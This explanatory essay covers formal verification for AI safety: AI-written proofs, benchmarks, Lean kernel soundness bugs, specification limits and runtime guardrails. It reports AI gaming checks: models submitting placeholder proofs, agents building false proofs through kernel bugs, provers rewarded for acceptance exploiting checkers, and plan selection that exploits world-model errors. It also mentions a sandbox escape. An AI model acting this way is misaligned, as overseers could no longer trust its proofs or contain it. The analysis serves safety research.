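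The missing specification is the hardest problem to solve, because restricting a program's form does not produce one. Leroy relied on decades of work on what C programs mean, and the seL4 team needed only about four person-months to write its abstract specification. No comparable starting point exists for "gives good medical advice" or "does not manipulate the user".

Restricted classes are more immediately useful for the programs that AI systems write. If a language model writes a Linux extension, the eBPF verifier checks the code as it would check a person's, without requiring any information about the model. The guarantee covers the extension regardless of how the model works or what else it might do. Such guarantees are available only for tasks that a program in the restricted class can perform, which excludes conversations in which the model advises a person.

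## How far has AI cut the cost of writing proofs?

The proof for the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. By late 2026, AI models were writing proofs of similar or greater size in weeks or months, and people rarely read them. The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to prove.

### Why proofs are hard to find and easy to check

A formal proof is a list of steps. A checker goes through the list roughly once and confirms each step is valid, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. Finding a proof is much harder. If there are two options at every step, there are $2^n$ possible proofs with $n$ steps. For 40 steps, that is about 1.1 trillion. Real proof assistants offer far more than two options at each step.

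A lemma, which is a claim proved on the way to the main one, can make the search much smaller. Suppose a prover knows a claim that lies halfway along the proof. It can then search for a proof of the lemma and, separately, for a proof of the goal from the lemma:

$$2^{2n} \quad\text{becomes}\quad 2^n + 2^n = 2^{n+1}.$$

For 40 steps, this leaves about 2.1 million possibilities. But the prover first has to find the lemma. If it tries $M$ candidate lemmas, it may have to search $M \cdot 2^{n+1}$ possibilities, which is an improvement only if $M$ is below $2^{n-1}$, or about 520,000 in this case. Finding the right invariant for the water tank was a small example of the same problem.

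Language models guess steps and lemmas far better than chance. If a model picks a correct next step with probability $p$, it gets a 100-step proof right on the first attempt with probability $p^{100}$. With $p = 0.9$, it needs about 38,000 complete attempts on average, and with $p = 0.99$ fewer than three. If a checker could detect every wrong step immediately, the model with $p = 0.9$ would need only about 111 guesses in total.

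A proof step can be valid and still lead to a dead end. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a way to detect some dead ends in proofs about seL4. A model proposes a step, a set of rules repairs simple mistakes in it, and the proof assistant Isabelle runs it. Other tools then look for a counterexample to what remains to be proved. If they find one, the remaining claim is false and can't be proved, so the system abandons that branch.

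### A benchmark that lasted eight months

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) measured how well language models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the inputs. The model may change its program between attempts to make the proof easier.

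The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for programs in the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for many proof steps, while Lean relies on them less. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the answers for cheating, such as using a placeholder instead of a proof.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) revisited 423 of the Lean tasks in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in the original study. With the same method but fewer attempts at the hardest tasks, the newer GPT-5.4 did hardly any better. It did far better when it could reason before answering, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts.

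| Setup for GPT-5.4 | All 423 tasks | 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, five attempts | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Agent, up to 10 calls to the model | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| Agent, up to 30 calls | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| Agent, up to 50 calls | 95.0% | 87.1% |

The 10-call runs cost about \$65 in total, or 15 cents per task, assuming the best possible discounts for repeated text. The tasks are short exercises, so a high score on them is weak evidence about performance on large programs.

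Yao also tried splitting the work among several agents. One agent planned the proof, sent subagents to explore different strategies and kept the most useful partial results. With 50 calls, this system solved only 67.8% of the tasks. A later design beat the single agent on tasks of medium difficulty while using less text, but did worse on the hardest ones, where working without interruption mattered most.

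### Mathematics by the million lines

Much longer proofs do need to be split into parts. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians had started writing one in Lean in 2024 and expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. They output about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 200,000 for each theorem they proved along the way.

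The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used it to decide what to prove next, and many could work at once because using a theorem requires only its statement, not its proof. The final proof rests on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

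A month later, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes an alternative route around one of the flawed arguments. In November, Axiom released another 16 million lines, which cover a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*).

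In both of the large proofs, mathematicians had already found the main lemmas. Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and Axiom gave its agents a blueprint drawn from the literature. The speed therefore mainly shows how well AI can fill in a known outline. Finding new arguments, as AI did in its work on the Riemann hypothesis, is a different task.

Proofs of this size are no longer trivial to check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to check the Fermat proof. He could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof still took little computing compared with generating six billion tokens of output.

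### Proofs about software in use

The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code in 102 days with the help of Claude Code, which would be about seven person-months if both had worked on it every day. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 per line for seL4. They did not need to read the proof, because the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checks it.

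One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or an error from a known list. The theorem holds for every order in which several processor cores might act, and it covers power failures. It applies to the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. xv6 was not designed with verification in mind, and the work exposed 11 bugs in it, some of which could crash the kernel.

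Not all of the saving over seL4 comes from AI. Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on existing methods for reasoning about concurrent programs and an existing formal model of the processor. Their theorem is also weaker in one respect. The seL4 proof implies that every request to the kernel eventually returns, whereas a version of xv6 that never printed anything would satisfy the "hello world" theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by running the system. They also designed the overall method and many of the specifications themselves, and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper.

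In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem verified 123 widely used open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. Claude then proved that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and a program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines (OpenNET, 2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*). The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The specification mostly rules out crashes and memory errors, so a library that passes can still return wrong answers.

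*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents built at Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties of the software behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. One is that an attacker who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code.

Two smaller projects suggest that such work is spreading beyond the largest AI companies. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code already in use into Lean and leaving the proofs to commercial AI provers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers, including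 the program's standard library code.

### What carries over to trained networks

These successes depend on things that a trained network lacks. Fermat's Last Theorem had an agreed statement and a proof to follow, and Anthropic could compare Claude's version of the statement with the one already in Lean's library. Software usually has no finished proof, but programmers divide it into functions whose purposes suggest lemmas. Developers can also change code that makes a proof difficult. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the bugs they found and disabled some unsafe code that students used for debugging.

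A general-purpose language model has no agreed specification and no parts with known purposes, and its developers cannot rewrite one difficult part without changing the rest.

Making proofs easier to write also does not remove the structureless errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' guarantees for tiny transformers. An AI prover might find a better explanation of a network, which would help the proof as a good lemma does, but the proof would still have to account for whatever the explanation left out.

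The gains do carry over to the conventional software around a model. Under the xv6 theorem, a user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the program can print anything but cannot corrupt the kernel. The same would be true if the program were an AI agent.

### The effort moves to specifications

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run establishes that the code is correct. A proof establishes only the statement the AI chose to prove, and that statement may not capture everything the code should do.

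The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read those in 130 hours, while reading the 6.5 million lines of proof would take about 16 working years. Reviewing only the 26,000 lines saves nearly all of that time, but it requires expert judgement, and a mistake in those lines can undermine the whole result.

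An author can discover some mistakes in a formal statement when the proof fails. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but can't be proved because it is false. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If the specification for adding binary numbers left out the condition on the sum, a program that always returned a single 0 would pass.

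The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for a theorem that gives an exact list, because a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false. A proof that a system meets its safety specification gives no such evidence that the specification is right, because the proof still succeeds if someone forgot to prohibit a kind of harm.

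There is some evidence on how often AI-written statements miss their target, though it does not amount to an error rate:

- OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of them (13%) does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.
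- Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that AI had translated for their benchmark, and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some of these flaws came from the translation and others from incomplete specifications that people had written.
- Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

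Experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported, in a public dispute with the developers of a verified cryptographic library, that part of the specification used the wrong rounding constant. The specification described the wrong function, so a proof that the code matched it would not have revealed the error.

Speed can make these problems worse, because a flawed definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI's role but warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

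Anthropic's use of fuzz tests avoids much of this work, because "the program does not crash" is already a precise condition and only has to be extended to more inputs. Many tests of language models have no such condition, because a person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

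## What does a safety proof leave unproved?

AI has made proofs much cheaper to write, but every proof still depends on a trusted base that it does not itself establish. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof that passes a checker guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

- The checker is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
- The axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't imply a contradiction.
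- The specification captures what people mean by "safe".
- The mathematical model matches the system as deployed, including its surroundings.

The soundness of a proof checker and the consistency of the axioms are mathematical claims, though tests cannot establish them. People have to judge whether the specification matches what they want and whether the model matches the world, because these are not mathematical questions.

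### Bugs in the checker

Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that makes the final check of every proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, anyone can use that proof to prove anything, including that a dangerous system is safe. In 2026, AI helped people find several ways to make the kernel accept such a proof.

Patrick Hulin found one in July with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, explains in its release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, that the trick worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The trick did not work against comparator, the tool the organisation recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

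The next bug was more serious, because comparator did not stop it (*Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*). On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped some parameters without checking them when it built simplified versions of certain nested data types. The false proof hid an invalid expression in those parameters.

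The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda examined the expression that the kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the kernel bug.

In September, the Lean FRO fixed three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models (*Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*). One was in the kernel's record of which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even where its own test would not have matched them. Its results therefore depended on the order in which it compared expressions, and an OpenAI agent used this to build two false proofs. Nanoda caught both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the three bugs. The last bug let an attacker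 make a counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, but only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

All three bugs require a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to a mathematician checking her own work. They are a serious concern when a proof is used to approve an AI system for deployment, because the proof may come from an AI that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

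The main remedy is to check each proof with several independent programs. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two redundant components of any kind each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But someone who can study both checkers can build a proof that exploits a bug in each, as the Collatz proof did. Checkers may also share bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a checker written in Lean so that people can prove things about the checker itself. In July, that checker had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types was translated from the kernel's.

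More checkers are now available, and by late November the Lean Kernel Arena, which compares them publicly, had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, while nine entries accepted at least one. Using several checkers need not add much time, since the fastest checked Lean's main mathematical library in about a minute, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. The Lean FRO plans a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel it ships.

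Rejecting 97 invalid proofs doesn't prove that a kernel is sound. Still, the checker is a manageable risk because it is a small program that every user shares. Each fix benefits everyone, and people can recheck old proofs afterward. Fixing the checker and rechecking proofs help less if a dangerous system has already been running because of a false proof.

The code around the kernel can fail too. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes in his slides *Lean* (2026) how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the result correct for every input. A later search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and an attacker could use it to make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that Lean programs rely on to run.

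Hardware can also undermine a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them. In one type of attack, a program reads a row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

### Consistent axioms

The usual safety claim is that no input ever leads to a violation. Any such claim proved from consistent axioms is true, which Kang and Kim show by contradiction. If the axioms proved that a program is safe, but input $x_0$ made it break the specification after $s_0$ steps, the record of those steps could be turned into a proof that the program is unsafe. The axioms would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so they would be inconsistent.

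Nobody can completely remove a safety proof's dependence on the consistency of its axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that includes enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger set may prove it, but then people have to trust the stronger set. Kang and Kim still consider proofs worthwhile because they let people rely on a single claim, which all such proofs share and logicians have studied for a century, instead of taking the safety of each new program on trust.

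The axioms of standard mathematics are the least worrying part of the trusted base. Axioms that engineers add for a particular project deserve more suspicion. If engineers assume in one axiom that a tank's sensor is exact and in another that it reads 10 units too low, the two axioms contradict each other, and anyone can use them to prove any controller safe.

### Why "do no harm" is hard to specify

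Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. Aspirin may help one person with a headache but endanger another who has a bleeding disorder. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then a verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

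A specification that defines harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise can still permit preventable deaths and forbid life-saving work. The sample specification in Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA counts a harm only if the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. If an AI runs the ventilators of hospital patients who would die without it, the specification lets the AI allow any of them to die. It also forbids an AI from running a vaccination campaign that saves 1,000 lives but is almost certain to cause a severe allergic reaction in someone who would otherwise have stayed healthy. Comparing the AI with a competent doctor instead would require somebody to define what a competent doctor would do.

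Developers can use a measurable substitute for harm in the specification, such as the number of patients who return to hospital within 30 days. In ordinary conditions, fewer returns probably mean better care. But a system that optimises this number could also lower it by making it harder for sick patients to come back. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proof does not rule this out, because it guarantees only the measurable condition. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning.

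Learning the specification from people's behaviour is difficult because many different goals can explain the same choices. Someone who always takes the same road to work may like the view, want to save time or not know another route. Observing more of the same commutes won't show which reason is right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data leave such ambiguity even with infinite data.

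Harm to others is hard to specify even when everything involved is software. A commenter in an online debate about formal verification gave the example of a program that sends seemingly harmless requests to a remote database server and triggers an unknown bug. A programmer can prove that her own program resists attacks because she has its code and knows what it should do, but to prove that it never damages another system, she would need a description of every system it might reach, including any undiscovered bugs.

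Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, or at least of what training should optimise. Training a chatbot on human ratings, for example, also optimises an imperfect measure. The reply is a fair defence against rival methods, but it doesn't make the specification easier to write.

They also suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them conflict. An AI that compared two definitions of harm might produce the ventilator case, and people could then decide which definition handles it better. However, the comparison won't reveal a harm that both definitions leave out.

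Narrow specifications are much more feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a set time or has a remote off switch. Such requirements limit what an AI can do, so nobody has to define every harm it might cause.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Small errors in the world model also weaken a proof, as the self-driving car showed. By the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, a system with a valid proof stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ limits the chance of a modelling error at each step. With the car's figures, an $\epsilon$ of one in a million and ten decisions a second, the guarantee fades within days:

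| Steps | Running time | Guaranteed chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 99% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 12 days | 0.005% |

To guarantee 99% over a million steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in 100 million.

The formula requires the limit $\epsilon$ to hold at every step, whatever has happened before, as long as the model has been right so far. A one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, considered separately, is not enough. A model could meet that weaker condition and still be certain to fail exactly once in a million steps, at an unpredictable step, so the guarantee over a million steps would be zero.

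Someone also has to know $\epsilon$. If a model makes no errors in three million independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a million. The same confidence in a rate below one in 100 million would require 300 million error-free trials, which would take almost a year at ten trials a second. Like ordinary test results, these results apply only while conditions stay as they were in the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, so conditions are unlikely to stay the same.

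The AI's own choices can also raise the error rate. If an AI searches through many plans for one that the verifier will pass, it may find a plan that passes only because the model is wrong about it. An error rate estimated from ordinary plans would then understate the error rate among the plans the AI selects.

Engineers can reduce the risk by including more possibilities in the model than can really occur, but they may then be unable to prove that any useful system is safe. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, even if the brakes engage instantly. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out one metre ahead at any moment, no controller that drives at that speed can be proved safe.

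A model may also leave out a possibility. In July 2026, a sandbox failed through a path that its developers' tests had not covered. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on a model without that path would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

### Is the physical world too complicated?

In 2024, the critic Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. If that is right, proofs about an AI's physical effects lack a foundation.

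Omohundro replied that the basic laws are known. He argued that the standard model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity cover everything in ordinary human experience, with exceptions only in extreme conditions such as those in black holes and the early universe. Engineers have simpler models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are translating such models into Lean.

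Another participant in the debate objected that physicists don't derive those simpler models from the basic laws, but use experiments to help choose different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. Someone who knew only the basic laws and had never seen water freeze would not know how ice behaves under high pressure. A third participant thought that someone with unlimited computing power could derive water's freezing point from the laws, but agreed that this probably doesn't help formal verification.

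Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells contain, and only observation can reveal that. This supports Dickson's main point, whatever the status of the basic laws of physics.

Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems to be simple to model. Chip makers follow design rules that keep circuits well away from conditions in which they might malfunction, so they do not need to simulate every atom. The same approach could work for a valve, a lock or a power station's control system, but it does not work for a human body or an economy, which nobody designed to be predictable.

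Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too chaotic to model accurately. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is a good answer if the uncertainty estimates are right, but for a complex situation the resulting guarantee may be too weak to justify deployment.

They add that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world that well, they argue, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI pursuing a goal needs only one plan that works, and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across its weights in a form that people can't inspect.

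Finally, they argue that every strategy for safe AI assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is their strongest reply, because people can examine and challenge a written assumption, and monitors can check whether it still holds. But explicit assumptions may still be wrong, and a precise percentage can make people more confident than the evidence warrants.

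In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, says that developers who rely on a world model must still show that the model is accurate. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. That work overlaps with building a world model, which also requires a list of possible failures. A formal proof adds most when the individual assumptions are easy to check but combine in too many ways for a person to follow.

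### The case of DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan includes DNA synthesisers that will not make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove a sequence safe for humans, which he said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He argued that scientists do not know what all the DNA in the human body does, and that they recently discovered structures in the gut whose purpose is unknown. A full proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond what is possible today.

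Omohundro answered that they had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Checking whether a sequence is on the list is easy, so this version avoids the objection about microbiology.

It also gives a much weaker guarantee. The proof would show only that the machine follows the list, and the safety of the listed sequences would depend on the board's judgement. Researchers often need sequences that nobody has made before, so the board would have to keep approving new ones. It would also have to consider whether a customer could join several harmless fragments into something dangerous. A list of forbidden pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention as a possible specification, would interfere less with research, but the machine would then make any dangerous sequence the list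 didn't cover.

Even so, a machine that provably follows an approved list would be useful. It would stop an AI that had taken over a laboratory's computers from ordering an unlisted virus, if the AI could not change the list or tamper with the machine.

### What better AI changes

In 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he predicted a surge in safety applications. The experts were right about theorem proving, and if anything too cautious. According to the Lean FRO, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a famous result on the gaps between prime numbers in September 2026, and the improved result has a version in Lean. The objection that proofs take too much expert labour is now much weaker, at least for conventional software.

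Dickson's objection has weakened much less. AI can draft a model of a cell or a power grid faster than a person can, but somebody still has to measure how the real system behaves. Better AI can also find cases where people's ideas of harm conflict, but it can't make them agree.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for useful verification. That remains true for proving general claims about a language model's behaviour. Omohundro accepts that direct proofs about transformers are unlikely to be practical. He would instead place a gatekeeper between the AI and the world, and require the AI to supply a proof with each solution. Nobody would have to analyse the weights, but each solution would need a specification and, if it affects the physical world, a world model.

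Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software can replace general AI. He doesn't expect it to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also doesn't think people would keep using AI only as a tool that answers questions, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically.

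Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. That may be true for designing a circuit or planning a delivery route. But a request such as "help my company grow" has no formal statement, and companies now sell agents for this kind of open-ended work.

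## What assurance is possible without a proof about the whole system?

A developer who can't prove anything useful about an AI system as a whole can still check each output before it takes effect, or run many tests and calculate how often the system might fail. Both methods work on systems that nobody understands, but both need a reliable way to judge outputs. Tests also can't show that a system's failure rate is as low as people expect of aircraft.

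### Replacing rejected outputs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe a simple filter. A model $M$ turns an input $i$ into an output, and a judge function $J$ returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input. The filtered system is

$$F(i) = \begin{cases} M(i) & \text{if } J(i, M(i)) = 1 \\ d(i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

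where $d(i)$ is a default output that the judge approves. If the water level is 98 and a neural network commands "add 5", the judge rejects the command and the filter sends "remove 5" instead. Every output of $F$ satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, as long as the network and the judge always finish. This is a gatekeeper in its simplest form, without the mathematical models that ARIA planned to build around it.

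The judge needs extra computing time, and the system becomes less useful each time the default replaces a good answer. The system also needs a suitable default. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car in traffic needs a backup controller.

Melo and colleagues do not define the judge. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, try to build one for AI agents from a language model and a logic solver. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of \$800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a \$450 flight that lands on 16 March and a \$300 hotel stay from 15 March. The system extracts the prices and dates from the agent's records, and the solver finds that the total is within budget but the hotel stay starts a day early.

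On three benchmarks, this judge was on average 16.6% more accurate than a language model that judged the agent's work directly. However, the researchers took the majority vote of three language models as the correct verdict, and the judge used one of those three models in the main tests. The solver also proves only that the verdict follows from the extracted facts and the stated rules. If the language model misreads a fact or leaves out a rule, the solver can approve a harmful action.

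### Looking further ahead

A judge that checks only the immediate result can approve an action that makes later harm unavoidable. Suppose the tank's inlet valve, once opened, stays open for three minutes and adds 5 units per minute. If the controller opens it when the level is 90, the level is an acceptable 95 after one minute but an unsafe 105 after three.

Shielding avoids this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield permits an action only if the system can still meet the specification afterwards. In this tank, it prevents the controller from opening the valve above 85. To build a shield, a program marks the forbidden states, then works backwards, marking every state where no action is sure to avoid the marked states. It stops when there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states are safe, and the shield blocks any action that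 could lead out of them. The learner can choose freely among the other actions, even early in training.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding under that name in 2018. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues published a probabilistic version, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to a violation. Both versions need a world model and a calculation that covers every state in it. That is feasible for a tank or a small robot, but not for an agent that uses the internet.

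### Answers that come with proofs

For some tasks, the model can make the judge's work easier by supplying a certificate with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call such models self-proving. They trained one to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. For 12 and 30 it is 6, and the certificate is a pair of whole numbers, here −2 and 1, for which

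$$(-2)\cdot 12 + 1\cdot 30 = 6.$$

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 12 and 30. Any number that divides 12 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. A wrong answer has no certificate. The answer 3 fails because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6, and 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

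| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for valid proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Users of the first model know it is almost always right, but can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The last model fails to prove 4% of its answers, but users who accept only proved answers never accept a wrong one.

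In the general definition, the verifier may question the model over several rounds, and may accept a wrong answer with a small probability of at most $s$. This bound holds for every question and any model, however capable. If the verifier accepts a model's proofs on a share $\beta$ of typical questions, the model answers at least a share $\beta - s$ of typical questions correctly.

The method of Amit and colleagues requires a separate model and a hand-written verifier for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that learn their task, which could help where nobody can write one. But a learned verifier may have weaknesses that a capable model can exploit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person as the verifier and allows for their mistakes. None of these approaches supplies a definition of a correct answer, and while we have one for the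 greatest common divisor, we don't have one for harmless advice.

### The most cautious plausible theory

When nobody knows which world model is right, a guardrail can use several, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. It estimates the chance that a proposed action will cause harm under each model. If one of the models is correct, the highest estimate is a safe upper limit, because the correct estimate can't exceed it.

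A committee that included every conceivable theory would forbid almost everything, so the guardrail drops theories that the data have made too implausible. It ranks them by their probability given the data $D$, and keeps the $n$-th theory $\tau_n$ if

$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D).$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value keeps more theories. Suppose there are three:

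| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 0.87%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guardrail keeps A and B and uses 2%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it also keeps C and uses 60%, so it would probably block the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm from any action. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be less than $\delta$ times the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. If that probability was one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below one in 20 million. With $\alpha$ that small, a theory that the data have almost ruled out could still block an action.

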